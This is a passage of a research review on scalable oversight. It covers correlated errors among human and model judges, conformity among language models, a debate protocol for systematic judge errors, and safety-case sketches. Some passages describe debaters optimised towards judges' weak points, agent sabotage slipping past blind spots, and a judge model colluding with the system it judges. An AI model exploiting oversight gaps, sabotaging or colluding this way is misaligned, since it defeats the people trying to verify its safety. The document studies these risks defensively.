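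Lost information is the most direct drawback of decomposition. Hidden profile experiments show that groups often miss a conclusion when the evidence for it is spread among their members. Written subanswers should help, since nobody has to remember to mention them, but only if someone asks the right subquestion. The evidence from Ought's relays is weaker because they had no comparison group. Model judges can read far more than a person can in 15 minutes, so designers could give each one a larger share of the problem, but people would then find it harder to check each model's work.

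### Failures of individual judgment

Short tasks and rest deal with most tiredness. Judges' failure to notice rare errors is more worrying because it depends on what they expect, and they will have good reason to expect correct answers from a capable system.

Anchoring is hard to avoid in iterated amplification because H has to read X's subanswers to use them. H could form an opinion on each subquestion before reading X's answer, but only when H knows enough to do so. Checking a subanswer afterwards may not help. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when those answers were wrong. Giving H evidence without a verdict looks more promising, though the best support for it comes from one fact-checking study.

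Judges can share blind spots without communicating. The superforecasters and experts in the persuasion tournament disagreed about AI, but both groups underestimated its progress. In an amplification tree, people with similar training could likewise make the same error at every leaf. Test questions with known answers can reveal such an error, but the judges' accuracy on them may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

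Panels and juries offer little guidance on hidden errors, such as those in obfuscated arguments, because their members rarely gain from a flaw that nobody can find.

### Correlated errors among language models

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether a panel of different models provides independent opinions. Nine models from seven developers classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

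The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39. Averaging n equally good judges whose errors have correlation ρ reduces error variance as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The nine models were therefore equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% as a panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

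Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison makes people look better than they are, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

Models also often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

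*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. With that much correlation, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, since an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

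Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that have no publicly known connection. They gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compares pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to infer whether each model accepted a claim. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

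The formula they use shows why the effect is small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both models would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce it more, to 6.8%.

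### Conformity among language models

Models can also influence one another. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models on questions alone, then again after showing them answers attributed to other models. These answers were invented, like the medians in the falsified Delphi experiments. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

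| Questions | One wrong peer | Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | Four wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 11.2% | 15.3% | 22.8% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 36.5% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 42.5% | 54.9% | 71.0% |

Some of these models had only guessed the right answer, and following four peers may be reasonable when a model is guessing. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers a model had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

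Making models more resistant to wrong peers can also make them less likely to accept corrections from peers who are right. With the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer valid corrections. Reasoning through the question first was the only method that improved both figures, and it did so only on MMLU, where models could often work out the answer themselves. On the other two datasets, it made models more resistant to wrong peers but less likely to accept corrections.

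Other experiments found different rates of conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), one model's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% in one test when the wrong majority shrank from six to three. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found an average rate of only 13.3% in 12 open models facing seven wrong peers. It compares this with about 32% in Solomon Asch's experiments, where people judged line lengths after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When the models reasoned before answering, their rate halved to 6.7%.

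In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the correct answer reduced conformity to about 5.5%. For models, the effect of an ally depended on group labels, even arbitrary ones such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". An ally from the majority's group made no significant difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. The unlabelled dissenter in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment did help. Because these results differ, designers should test a dissenter in their own system before relying on one.

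Having the models first answer separately would prevent this kind of conformity, as separate answers do in Delphi's first round. It would not remove the correlations Kohli found, because those models never saw one another's answers.

### Questions chosen by an optimising system

If a debater earns more reward when judges make a mistake in its favour, training pushes it towards questions on which they make that mistake, even if nobody intends this. Delphi organisers do not usually choose questions because the panel will get them wrong. A lawyer may look for a jury's weak points, but cannot practise on thousands of juries before the trial.

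*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate protocol for judges who make systematic errors. It assumes that the judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the judges' answers on any set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total.

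If Alice's case for a false statement relies on the judges' mistakes, Bob can correct them. Bob can also overrule correct answers, so Alice wins only if her argument holds no matter which answers Bob changes. Irving's result assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power. To stop Bob from changing the rules midway, the protocol saves a copy of Bob at the start and asks it whether to overrule each answer. The copy would have to plan far ahead, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

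The protocol also rejects true statements that lack a robust argument. Suppose ε is 1% and fewer than 1% of all questions are about a certain drug. Bob can then overrule every answer about the drug, so Alice cannot establish anything that depends on those answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a similar problem in a comment, using the example of whether a particular computer program will ever stop running.

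The value of ε also depends on which questions one counts. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people ordinarily receive, from the induced distribution, the leaf questions that trained debaters produce. Suppose judges are always wrong on a particular 1% of ordinary questions and always right on the rest. If half the leaf questions come from that 1%, the judges will be wrong on half of them.

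Developers can run the debaters to see which questions reach the judges. But the mix of questions can change as training continues, so an earlier measurement of the judges' accuracy may no longer apply.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers to check the judges against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes produce more accurate answers. If developers also knew which distribution of questions to use, they could learn something about ε by comparing these answers with the judges'. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

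Neither answer fully resolves the objection. A better team will find mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but not those its members share. Raising ε as far as the task allows gives Bob as much power as possible, but does not show that the judges' errors stay within that limit.

Gorbett and colleagues give a way to detect some of the errors that judges share without knowing the correct answers. A judge who is asked separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger, and says yes both times, must be wrong once. Two judges who both do this share an error, so counting such cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. In tests on models' written answers, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

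The check misses judges who consistently get both statements the wrong way round, so it gives only a minimum for ε. That minimum could show that ε is higher than developers had assumed, but Irving's protocol requires a maximum.

### How distillation copies systematic error

Distillation removes much of the random error in judgments and keeps the systematic error. In the earlier example of judges with a shared bias of 3 and independent deviations, a single judge's answer had an expected squared error of 109. A model trained on thousands of their answers to similar questions cannot predict the random deviations, so it learns something close to the average answer. Its squared error may fall to about 9, the square of the shared bias.

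The model can therefore be much more accurate than any of the people who trained it, but it keeps their entire bias, because nothing in the training answers shows that they are all too high by 3. The model can also learn more specific mistakes. If judges tend to underestimate anything that grows exponentially, it can learn to underestimate those things and little else.

In iterated amplification, a person uses the current model's answers to build training examples for the next model. Any mistakes the person misses in those answers pass into the next model, along with any new ones the person makes. Repeating the cycle with different people will not help if they share the bias behind the mistakes.

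Training by reward can make systematic error worse. Christiano pointed out that if an overseer fails at random 1% of the time, the average reward for any action changes by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little to make a terrible action attractive. But if all the failures concern one type of action, its reward is wrong every time, and training teaches the model to take actions of that type.

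Bowkis and colleagues expect training for human approval to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they do not.

### Safety arguments that depend on human judgment

Two papers from the UK AI Security Institute examine what these errors would mean for a developer deciding whether a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent trains through debate, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins.

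Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. For systematic errors, a developer would have to establish limits on how far human judgment departs from the truth and how far the imitation departs from human judgment.

To test human judgment, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. In other subjects, researchers could at least look for known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that good results in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that it is unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. The model that imitates human judges could also deliberately misrepresent their judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system it judges.

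They hope to reduce human error by giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge. They still expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they do not think current techniques make the overall argument strong.

The argument tolerates some mistakes because sabotage would take several bad actions, and the agent works in an isolated datacentre that developers reset after each task. Suppose a task involves 100 actions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and sabotage takes at least ten bad ones. If the errors are independent, sabotage would happen in fewer than one task in ten million. If the errors cluster because the judges have a blind spot for a whole group of actions, sabotage could happen in as many as one task in ten with the same average error rate.

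Bowkis and colleagues consider a later stage, in which AI agents do much of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe, and people and agents then combine the results into one assessment. To put numbers on their example of ten papers, suppose researchers start with even odds that a new system is dangerous, and each paper alone would halve those odds. The probability of danger falls to about 0.1% if the papers are independent, but only to 33% if they all rest on one uncertain assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper.

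The papers may share this kind of uncertainty because the same model wrote them, the same people reviewed them, or the research used the same methods. Checking papers in pairs can miss such dependence, because a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair is independent. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three facts: whether the first shows heads, whether the second does, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

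An assessor could rely on a few key papers instead, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI agents may make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to catching, and may produce more work than people can check carefully. In most sciences, later experiments expose a wrong conclusion, but here an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

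This is an argument about future systems, and nobody has yet measured how large the effect would be. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether agents can combine evidence about correlated events, and whether non-specialists can use agents to reproduce research with known results.

### Advantages of model judges

Model judges would also remove some problems that organisers of panels and juries have had to accept. A model does not tire as a person does, and developers can start it from the same state for every question. It then cannot come to expect few errors because it has just seen hundreds of correct answers, although its training or instructions may have given it the same expectation.

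A clean restart also allows experiments that are impossible with people. A juror cannot forget the first vote and deliberate again, but a researcher can run one copy of a model that has seen an answer and another that has not. The difference between their outputs shows how strongly the answer anchored the model. With a panel of models, researchers could run the same case with and without a secret ballot, a comparison that was not possible in the four-court survey.

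Researchers could also run an amplification scheme thousands of times. If a failure affects one judgment in a thousand, they need about 3,000 judgments for a 95% chance of seeing it. The four-court survey covered 367 trials. Hussain and Nielbo graded more than a million responses and could vary the peers' answers while keeping the questions the same.

Shared tests would make oversight methods easier to compare. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* argues that earlier experiments, particularly those on debate, do not generalise to other methods. It measures how much a method favours truthful systems over deceptive ones, and provides software for other researchers to run the same test.

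Model groups can also improve on their members. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three models with 500 human group chats on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The members' average score after discussion exceeded the group's best initial score in 18% of the human chats. This happened in 50% of runs with three copies of one mid-sized model, but in only 10% of runs with groups of another model.

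The models achieved this even though they followed majorities more often than people did, agreed earlier and mentioned less of the information that only one member had. But in 35% of the runs where all three models began with the right answer, the group scored lower after discussion. Developers could often avoid that loss by skipping discussion when all three first answers agree, though they would then miss any error that all three shared.

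Greater accuracy limits the harm from correlated errors. Two judges can't share more errors than the better one makes, so if that judge wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, the two can't both accept more than 1%. Gorbett and colleagues found that using probes instead of models' written answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so the improvement came entirely from accuracy.

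Because testing takes few resources, developers could also repeat it as the questions change. After each round of training, they could draw a new sample of the leaf questions the debaters now produce, have experts answer those they can, and test the judges again. This would show whether training was pushing debaters towards the judges' weak points on questions that experts can check. For questions that experts can't check, developers would still have to assume that the judges' errors follow a similar pattern.
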